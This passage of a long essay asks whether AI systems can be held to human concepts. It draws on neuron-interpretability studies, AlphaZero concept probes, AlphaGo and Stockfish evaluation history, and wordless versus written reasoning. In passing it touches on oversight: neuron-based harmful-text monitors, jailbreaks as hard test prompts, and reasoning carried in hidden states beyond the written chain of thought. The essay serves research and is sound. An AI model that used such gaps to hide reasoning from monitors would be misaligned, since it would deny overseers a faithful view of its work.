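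*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports mixed reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. That estimate and the 90% figure could both be right, since someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

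### Measuring what neurons do

Goodfire's November paper provides more systematic evidence from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total in each layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 of these with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, loss rose by 2.9%. They left one further expert, which processes every token, unchanged.

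Tigges and colleagues also defined a readable neuron differently. They traced which parts of the network drive the neuron and which parts use its output, rather than asking whether all the texts that activate it are about the same thing. They then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. A neuron can therefore respond to varied texts and still have a role that can be described briefly, though they accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

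The researchers' descriptions of neurons did well in three tests. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. AI agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. And when the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations, they repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation of those activations would have repaired.

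The 95% figure is less impressive if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 1% of passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about 16% of its flags would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison for a neuron that responds to Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a harder test of whether the description is precise.

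The 73% figure comes closer to measuring lost capability, because whatever the description misses makes the model's predictions worse. But it covers only one neuron at a time, and only that neuron's strong activations. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with simulations, errors in one layer would change the inputs to the next and could add up to a much larger loss.

Anthropic's November study focused on how a neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron affects the rest of a language model by adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer contributes. The size and sign of this contribution can change from one text to another, but it always lies along the same line. A neuron that responds to a confusing mixture of texts may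 therefore still have a consistent effect.

One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model promotes the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John" at all. Shone and Dunlap put the share of cases with two unrelated concepts at about 1% or less, based on what neurons add rather than what makes them fire. They also found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a reader doesn't have to relearn how to interpret them at each layer.

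Counting "John" as one concept is a choice, though, because a hacker's tool and an evangelist share little besides the name. This neuron would probably have scored poorly on the 2023 tests, which measured how well a description predicted when a neuron fires. The early and recent results can therefore both be right about the same neuron.

### How many neurons there are to read

A larger model can take longer to read even when its neurons are more readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) studied 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured the smallest share of neurons that could stay active on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had reported.

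In the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, the share fell and the number rose.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
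|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. In Gemma 3, a tenfold increase in parameters corresponded to about 4.5 times as many neurons.

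The total effort of reading a prediction is roughly

*N* × *s* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of neurons, *s* is the share needed and *t* is the time it takes to understand each one. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, *N* grew 36-fold and *s* fell by a little less than half. The effort would stay level only if each neuron became about 20 times quicker to understand. At five seconds per neuron, going through every neuron needed for a single token would take about 19 hours for the smallest model and almost 400 hours for the largest.

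Nobody would read a model this way, because AI systems can do much of the reading, and many neurons are probably useful on more than one token but need describing only once. Still, someone who wanted to know every neuron would have far more to learn in a larger model. The figures imply that the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons, close to the number of labelled concepts in Guide Labs' models, and that the largest has about 1.3 million.

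Some neurons also need more than one description. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers computed from the same input. The activation is SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where *g* is the gate, *u* is the other number and SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + *e*^(−*g*)). If *g* is 3 or −3 and *u* is 2 or −2, the four activations are about 5.7, −5.7, −0.28 and 0.28. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that these four sign combinations can have quite different functions. A reader who looks only at strong positive activations would miss the other three combinations. If every neuron needed a separate description for each combination, the largest Gemma 3 model would need more than 5 million descriptions.

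The 2.9% limit also becomes looser for better models when measured in compute. Under the original Chinchilla formula, a 2.9% rise in loss for a model at 2.0 nats would be equivalent to cutting its training compute by a factor of about three. At 1.8 nats, the same percentage rise would be equivalent to a cut by a factor of about 13, because the model is closer to the irreducible loss. These losses are only illustrative. But if the study had allowed every model the same equivalent cut in compute, the larger models would probably have had to keep more neurons, so the number kept would have risen even faster with model size.

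Goodfire's figure of 320 out of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) looks less sparse once it includes the expert that processes every token. The share of active neurons kept under the same rule then rises to about 18%. According to inneratom-ai, ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12%, which is still about 1.5 times the original.

Some of the apparent order in mixture-of-experts models may also come from the router, which sorts tokens before the expert neurons receive them. These neurons' strongest activations fall on few different tokens, which makes the neurons seem unusually selective. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

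People may not need to read every active neuron to understand a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, for example whether it continued with "is" or "are". They also found that neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Neurons have the advantage that they are already part of the model and need no reconstruction.

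But subject-verb agreement doesn't become more complicated as models grow. A large model's more advanced abilities might need many more neurons, and the total number used for a whole token doesn't show how many any one ability uses.

Readable neurons wouldn't make the whole network readable. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained models compress extra features into the residual stream rather than the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and because the residual stream has more need for compression. If that is right, a person could know what each neuron adds and still find it hard to tell what the next layer receives, because many contributions overlap in the residual stream.

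### Whether the descriptions use human concepts

Even a short, accurate description of a neuron may not name a concept people already had. "The letters *iy*, and also *do it yourself*" is easy to follow once someone explains how the neuron developed, but no one would have listed that combination as a concept before looking inside the network. A vocabulary fixed in advance would exclude it and lose any accuracy it provides.

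Finer distinctions raise a similar problem. If larger image networks replace one car neuron with many, the new neurons may match categories that people use, such as pickup trucks, or they may split cars by a combination of angle, colour and background that has no name. People could still describe such a neuron in familiar words, such as "red cars photographed from behind at night". The description would be longer, but people could understand it without learning a new concept.

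A high share of readable neurons therefore doesn't show how much performance a model would lose if it were held to human concepts. Researchers would also need to know how many of the neurons' descriptions fit a vocabulary chosen in advance, and how much worse the model performs without the neurons whose descriptions don't fit. None of the 2026 studies measured this across model sizes.

Shone and Dunlap's results are a small example of how relying on readable units can weaken safety monitoring. They used single neurons to detect harmful text, and the neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can use any signal that separates harmful text from harmless text, including signals that nobody can name. The comparison concerns the monitoring tool rather than the model, and the results can't show whether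 the difference grows with model size.

### The choice of test text

How readable a neuron seems also depends on the text researchers use to test it. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of the same neuron changed from one dataset to another. In the OpenAI study, changing the mix of passages reduced the share of well-explained neurons from 1.7% to 0.2%. What counts as strong activation depends on the text too. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and the activation values at those percentiles would shift if the text contained more of whatever a neuron responds to.

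In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, a pseudonymous LessWrong author, argues that this matters because interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post lists several kinds of text that would make a harder test:

- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself
- gibberish and rare tokens that make models behave strangely
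- system prompts, the instructions developers give a model before a conversation
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

It also proposes a test, that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The Colorado neuron might fail this test on a passage about Denver, because anyone reading the passage already knows that it concerns Colorado.

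The objection is especially relevant to comparisons across model sizes. Larger models tend to be much better at learning new patterns from a prompt, so ordinary text may underrepresent the abilities that distinguish them from smaller models. A larger model could have readable neurons for Colorado and the Titanic but much less readable ones for working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. A 2.9% average rise in loss could also come mostly from those harder predictions. Repeating the neuron counts and explanation scores at several model sizes, on prompts that require learning a new pattern, would show whether the encouraging results extend to the abilities that larger models add.

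## Chess and Go programs stronger than any human

The best chess and Go programs have been stronger than any human for years, so researchers can use them to study what happens to human concepts beyond human skill, which they can't do with small language models. These programs may win because they have concepts that humans lack, or because they use familiar concepts better. Restricting them to human concepts would weaken them much more in the first case.

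### Where superhuman play could come from

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman play: more computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have.

A program that wins by examining more positions would lose no strength if its designers held it to human concepts. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was close to being such a program. Experts had written its chess knowledge by hand, and *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World* attributes its one-point win over six games mainly to a search through millions of positions per second. A program that reasons in new ways with known concepts would lose little, as long as it could still weigh and combine them freely.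 A program with new knowledge would lose whatever strength that knowledge adds, at least until people learned it.

Schut and colleagues count both new reasoning and new knowledge as "superhuman knowledge". New reasoning would still add strength if a program were held to human concepts, but new knowledge might not, and their results can't fully separate the two.

Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of

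1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 75 points corresponds to a score of about 61%, and a lead of 250 points to about 81%.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network can't have come from human games. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result. A search procedure then explores promising moves and replies, using the network to evaluate each new position.

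In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that judged positions with a hand-written formula, and programmed another 116 themselves.

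For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the activations of one layer. For a concept with continuous values, the probe is *g*(*z*) = *w*·*z* + *b*, where *z* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights. A penalty pushes most of these weights to zero. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, including the start, when the network's weights were random. Comparing against the random network is important because, as Heap and colleagues found with language models, such a network can preserve a lot of structure from its input.

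Most concepts were hard to predict for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. In a longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the best probes for Stockfish 8's overall score accounted for more than 75% of its variation. AlphaZero had therefore learned most of the information that a human-written evaluation uses.

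This doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's own evaluation human concepts can explain. For that, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction and predicted AlphaZero's value from the concepts:

*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*).

Each *c* is a concept's value, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. When the only concepts were differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. In a second version with six broader concepts, material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 and became much more important from about 32,000. The sixth concept, imbalance, ended with almost no weight.

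These weights show which human concepts AlphaZero's evaluation follows, but not how much of the evaluation those concepts explain. Two evaluations could give a queen the same value and still score many positions differently.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the researchers, also compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The version with 32,000 training steps beat the one with 16,000 in all 100 games, and Kramnik thought this was mainly because it evaluated material better. He thought the next version handled king safety better, and the one after that was better at predicting which attacks would work. If Kramnik is right, much of AlphaZero's early improvement came from standard chess concepts, and later improvement came increasingly from better trade-offs between them.

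### What the human concepts leave out

The probes explain little about the second half of the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either are used to choose moves or compute features that weren't on their list. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using a list, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

Some human concepts also became harder to find as AlphaZero improved. Probes for Stockfish 8's threats score became more accurate during training and then less accurate. After 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers. Olah's conjecture would predict this for a program moving beyond human concepts, but the evidence is weak because a later layer may drop information that is no longer useful or store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Stockfish's formula is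 also only one way to define a threat.

Some of the mismatch arose because AlphaZero and Stockfish divide the work differently between evaluation and search. In 12 positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was far too favourable to White, and in all 12, Black's queen could be taken as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search plays out exchanges before scoring a position. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the next capture. The extra information in the network's evaluation is therefore a small amount of search rather than a new concept.

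Later studies suggest that strong chess networks can do more of this. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It builds on earlier evidence that Leela's network considers future moves even without a separate search. In such a network, extra computation is hard to distinguish from extra knowledge. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. The study measures how each layer's preferred moves would change a position's scores on Stockfish 8's concepts. It uses this 2016 evaluation because Stockfish's developers later deleted their handcrafted formula, and no newer readable one exists. Researchers are therefore studying improving programs with a set of concepts that has hardly changed.

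*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that one network uses deeper layers when it plays at a higher level. If AlphaZero works similarly, much of its extra strength could come from the layers that the probes explain least. But the two networks have different designs, and a layer can matter for strong play without containing a concept that people lack.

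Strong play can also depend on patterns that don't generalise. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a network with 270 million parameters that plays at 2750 Elo without search. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, its strength drops closer to amateur level. A new concept with general value should transfer better to Chess960. This network is weaker than AlphaZero, though, and has no search to correct its mistakes.

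Even a strong preference in a superhuman program may not reflect knowledge that people lack. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at how it answered a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, while the remaining two networks strongly preferred the alternative.

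### Searching for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that were on their list or that they recognised afterwards. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts by studying AlphaZero's plans. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and represented that direction by a list of numbers, *v*.

For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse sequence that it had considered. If a concept motivated the plan, its direction should score higher along the preferred sequence. They therefore looked for the *v* that would

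minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the better and worse sequences. Keeping ‖*v*‖₁ small sets most of the numbers in *v* to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. Suppose the activations are (5, 2) in the better sequence and (3, 4) in the worse one. Then *v* = (1, 0) satisfies the condition because 5 is greater than 3. A list of zeros would satisfy it too, so the procedure must exclude it. Comparing the better sequence with several worse ones, which branch off at different moves, makes it less likely that *v* fits by chance. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

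In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Schut and colleagues tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. The directions satisfied the condition on 99% of new comparisons for concepts about which pieces were on the board, but only about 76% for Stockfish's concepts. So the method can recover known concepts, though less reliably when they are complicated.

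To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. Schut and colleagues trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

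The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the same number of directions from either set:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried. That filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one and left about 1.7% of the original candidates.

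AlphaZero's games also produced slightly more varied activations. In one late layer, 17,184 positions from its games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 spanned by the same number of positions from human games. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack. But a direction could be missing from human games because the positions that need it rarely arise between people, even if a grandmaster would know how to play them.

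### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn these concepts. The participants were Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

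| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too low. The usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these results. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

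The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's moves, or after seeing its moves in unrelated positions, might have improved too. After the first round, the participants knew that the answers were often counterintuitive, and they may have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. Their test of the student program did include training on unrelated positions as a control, so the evidence that a concept was teachable is stronger for the program than for the people. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the two rounds, but there were so few that one set could easily have been harder.

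The scores could also understate what the players learned. Some of them mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another one.

The puzzles suggest that AlphaZero often uses familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, that weakness makes it worth giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Grandmasters know about provoked weaknesses and queen sacrifices, but this one was surprised to see them combined for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

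A second concept involved playing for space while a pawn down. One grandmaster found the right move in a first-round puzzle but missed it in a final-round one, rejecting a pawn advance that AlphaZero preferred to winning back material. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to material and more to space and active pieces. A system limited to human concepts could still weigh them differently than people do.

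It is hard to be sure that AlphaZero's concepts involve nothing more than familiar ones. As Schut and colleagues point out, any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound like the ones we already have, because it has to use existing words. They taught the concepts by example and didn't name them. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can use some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not that anyone could yet express it as a list of named concepts.

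### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The history of game engines gives more direct evidence about removing human concepts, because we can see how playing strength changed. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received each position as 48 grids of numbers. Some grids marked the stones on the board, and others described Go concepts that programmers had coded by hand, such as how many empty points surrounded a group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a chase called a ladder would succeed. Its training also began with games between strong human players.

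AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play, and its only input was the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported a rating of 5,185 for it, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

Most of this 1,446-point difference probably has little to do with human concepts. AlphaGo Zero had a newer type of network, and it used one network to choose moves and evaluate positions, where AlphaGo had used two. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, each of these changes added about 600 points.

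AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but kept the hand-made inputs and began its training on human games. Its rating was 4,858, which is 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's, and it lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. This gap combines the effects of the inputs, the human games and rollouts, which are quick simulated games that only Master used to help judge positions.

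The hand-made inputs also didn't limit what AlphaGo could represent, because its networks received the positions of the stones too and could form any other concept that helped. The 327 points suggest that starting from human knowledge can steer learning in a worse direction, more than they suggest that human concepts are inadequate.

In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day of training. This shows the disadvantage of copying people's moves, but not of using their concepts, since a player can choose different moves while thinking in the same concepts. AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders without hand-made input for them, though much later in its training than human beginners do. It may also have abstractions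 that human players lack, as Olah guessed, but the ratings can't show whether it does.

### Stockfish with and without its handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish offers a cleaner comparison, because its developers changed how it evaluated positions but kept the same search. Experts wrote the original evaluation, a formula combining concepts such as king safety and mobility, and tuned it over many test games. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that works from basic inputs, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. They then played the two versions against each other.

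| | One processor thread, short games | Eight threads, twice the time |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Network's lead (Elo) | 92.8 | 89.5 |
| Draws | 45% | 61% |
| Network's wins per loss | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The network gained about 90 points even though, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, it roughly halved the number of positions the engine could search per second. At equal speed, its lead would presumably have been larger.

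The second test gave each side about 16 times as much computation. The handcrafted version's disadvantage barely changed in Elo points but grew considerably in wins per loss. Elo differences are based on the average score, and stronger play led to more draws, which pull that score toward one half and so obscure a growing imbalance in the decisive games.

Not all of the 90 points come from dropping human concepts. The network had many more adjustable numbers than the formula, and a network limited to the formula's concepts but able to combine them more flexibly might have closed part of the gap. The developers also trained the network on scores from searches of moderate depth, so it could learn to predict in one step what the engine would otherwise have to calculate. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from stored computation rather than new knowledge.

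The gap then almost tripled in three years. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 points behind by the time the developers removed it in 2023. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, a copy of the developers' explanation, shows that they had frozen the handcrafted formula when they introduced the network. Any improvement to the network, such as better training data or a better design, would therefore have widened the gap. A fixed set of human concepts would fall behind in this way, but the result doesn't show how well human concepts would have done if people had kept adding to them.

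Removing the old formula had little effect. By then, the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that the game was nearly decided and speed mattered more than accuracy. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that combining the two evaluations gained about 20 points in 2020. In three tests of 100,000 games each in 2023, removing the formula lost only about 2 points. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, included a second, smaller network to evaluate lopsided positions quickly.

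The 2-point loss measures how much a written-out set of human concepts adds to an engine that already has a strong network, while the 250-point loss measures how much weaker the engine is with only those concepts. The 2-point loss could be small because the network had learned much of the same information. Schut and colleagues cite *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, by Pálsson and Björnsson, as evidence that Stockfish's network contains human-like concepts too.

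Human-designed inputs have since made a partial return. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records the addition to Stockfish of "threat inputs", which directly encode attacks between pieces, although the network could in principle work these out from the pieces' positions. Pohl's forum post *Stockfish TI is coming* reports that the extra inputs slowed the engine severely and that their benefit grew with thinking time. As in AlphaGo, the network can give these inputs any weight and isn't limited to them. Stockfish 18, which introduced them, was up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, but that gain includes the effects of other changes, so it doesn't show how much the threat inputs contributed.

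### How a small remainder can decide games

Engines limited to human concepts were already stronger than any human because they could search so many positions. The probes suggest that these concepts cover much of the information a self-taught program needs about a position. But strong programs evaluate most positions similarly, so the results of games between them depend on the few they evaluate differently.

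Suppose a program that evaluates positions using human concepts chooses a losing move in only 1% of positions where a better network would avoid it. In a game with 60 such positions, the chance that it chooses at least one losing move is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The two evaluations could therefore match very closely on average, even if their rare disagreements cause most of the difference in the programs' results.

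We can't tell how much of this remainder consists of new concepts. Some of it seems to be stored search results, and some a different weighting of familiar ideas. The remainder also decided only a minority of games when Stockfish's developers first tested the network. The handcrafted version won or drew about 60% of its games with one thread, and 68% with about 16 times as much computation.

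## AI systems that reason and write proofs in human language

The leading language models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. To find the price of three $4 tickets with $2 off the total, a model might write "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". Part of its reasoning has to pass through words and symbols that people know, whereas AlphaZero and Stockfish choose moves without putting anything into words. The most capable AI systems therefore already work under a partial constraint to use human concepts.

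### What the words constrain

A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in a row. To do more, it has to write a token, which joins the input and passes through the layers again. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. The last layer's hidden state usually consists of thousands of numbers, but only the chosen token is passed on from that layer.

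But the model's internal computation isn't limited to a vocabulary. The model can use distinctions that nobody has named to choose "12" as the next token, or to decide to multiply. Through attention, it can also use internal states computed at earlier tokens, so some information moves between steps without appearing in the text. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that researchers should study these internal states by default, rather than assume that the written steps are the reasoning.

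The constraint may also loosen as models grow. A theoretical paper, *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), derives a best length for the written reasoning on a given task, which is inversely proportional to the number of the task's dimensions that the model's internal states capture. If a larger model captures twice as many, it should write half as many steps and do more of the computation between them.

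### Reasoning in internal states

Writing out steps improves a model's answers. One model with 3 billion parameters solved 71.5% of the school-level problems in GSM8K when it wrote out its steps, and 38.3% when it answered immediately. Much of this gain could come from the extra computation itself, so a fair baseline would do the same amount of computation without words.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without writing out its steps in words. Coconut feeds the model's final hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of converting it to a token. This state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them in parallel without having to commit to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that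 require a lot of searching.

Some theory supports this advantage. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a result about working out whether a path connects two points in a network. The number of steps grows linearly with the size of the problem when a model reasons in internal states and quadratically when it reasons in written tokens, so a problem ten times larger takes 10 times as many internal steps or 100 times as many written ones. But *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a proof that the certainty needed for precise calculation inhibits exploration. A method that keeps many options open might therefore be worse at arithmetic.

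Fan and colleagues compared written reasoning with several wordless methods, including their own, LOTUS, at three model sizes. CODI trains a model to match a hidden state from another model that reasons in words. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training that has to recover each written step from the internal state. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Parameters | Written reasoning | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
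|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| 1 billion | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| 3 billion | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

The wordless methods did not pull clearly ahead of written reasoning as models grew, as they should have if words held larger models back more. CODI fell from 0.7 points behind written reasoning to 10.7 points behind. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) also found that earlier wordless methods scaled inconsistently, and its own 8-billion-parameter model had nearly twice Coconut's accuracy. LOTUS roughly kept pace with written reasoning, going from 1.4 points ahead to 1.5 behind, but its training runs varied by almost a point. On three other sets of problems, its average showed no clear trend, at 2.7 points ahead for the smallest size, 1.5 behind for the middle one and 1.8 ahead for the largest.

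LOTUS, the best wordless method, still relies on human concepts, because some of its accuracy comes from imitating written steps. It reserves six blocks of 25 positions between the question and the answer, and passes all 150 through the network six times. During training, each position has to predict the token that would appear there in a written solution. The finished model never writes these tokens, but when Fan and colleagues converted its internal states into words, the top choice matched the written solution 71% of the time. Without this prediction training, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.3%.

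LOTUS does at least six times as much arithmetic, because it processes 150 positions six times, while a written solution that fits in the same blocks requires processing at most 150 positions once. But LOTUS finishes this stage 2.5 times faster because a chip can process many positions at once. When the written solutions used full sentences, LOTUS was 6.9 times faster and about equally accurate. In these experiments, using words took more time but didn't make the answers noticeably worse.

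A comparison at matched compute could look different. When Fan and colleagues trained LOTUS with two passes instead of six, its accuracy dropped to 14.6%, so the amount of sequential computation matters. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* warns that methods that reason without words often change both the form of the reasoning and the compute budget, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference.

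The experiments therefore provide no evidence that larger models lose more by reasoning in words, but they can't rule it out. The models are small by current standards, and wordless training is much less developed than ordinary language training. School arithmetic is also a poor test of whether new concepts help, because people already have all the concepts it needs.

### Whether training makes the text harder to read

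Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing keeps the written steps readable.

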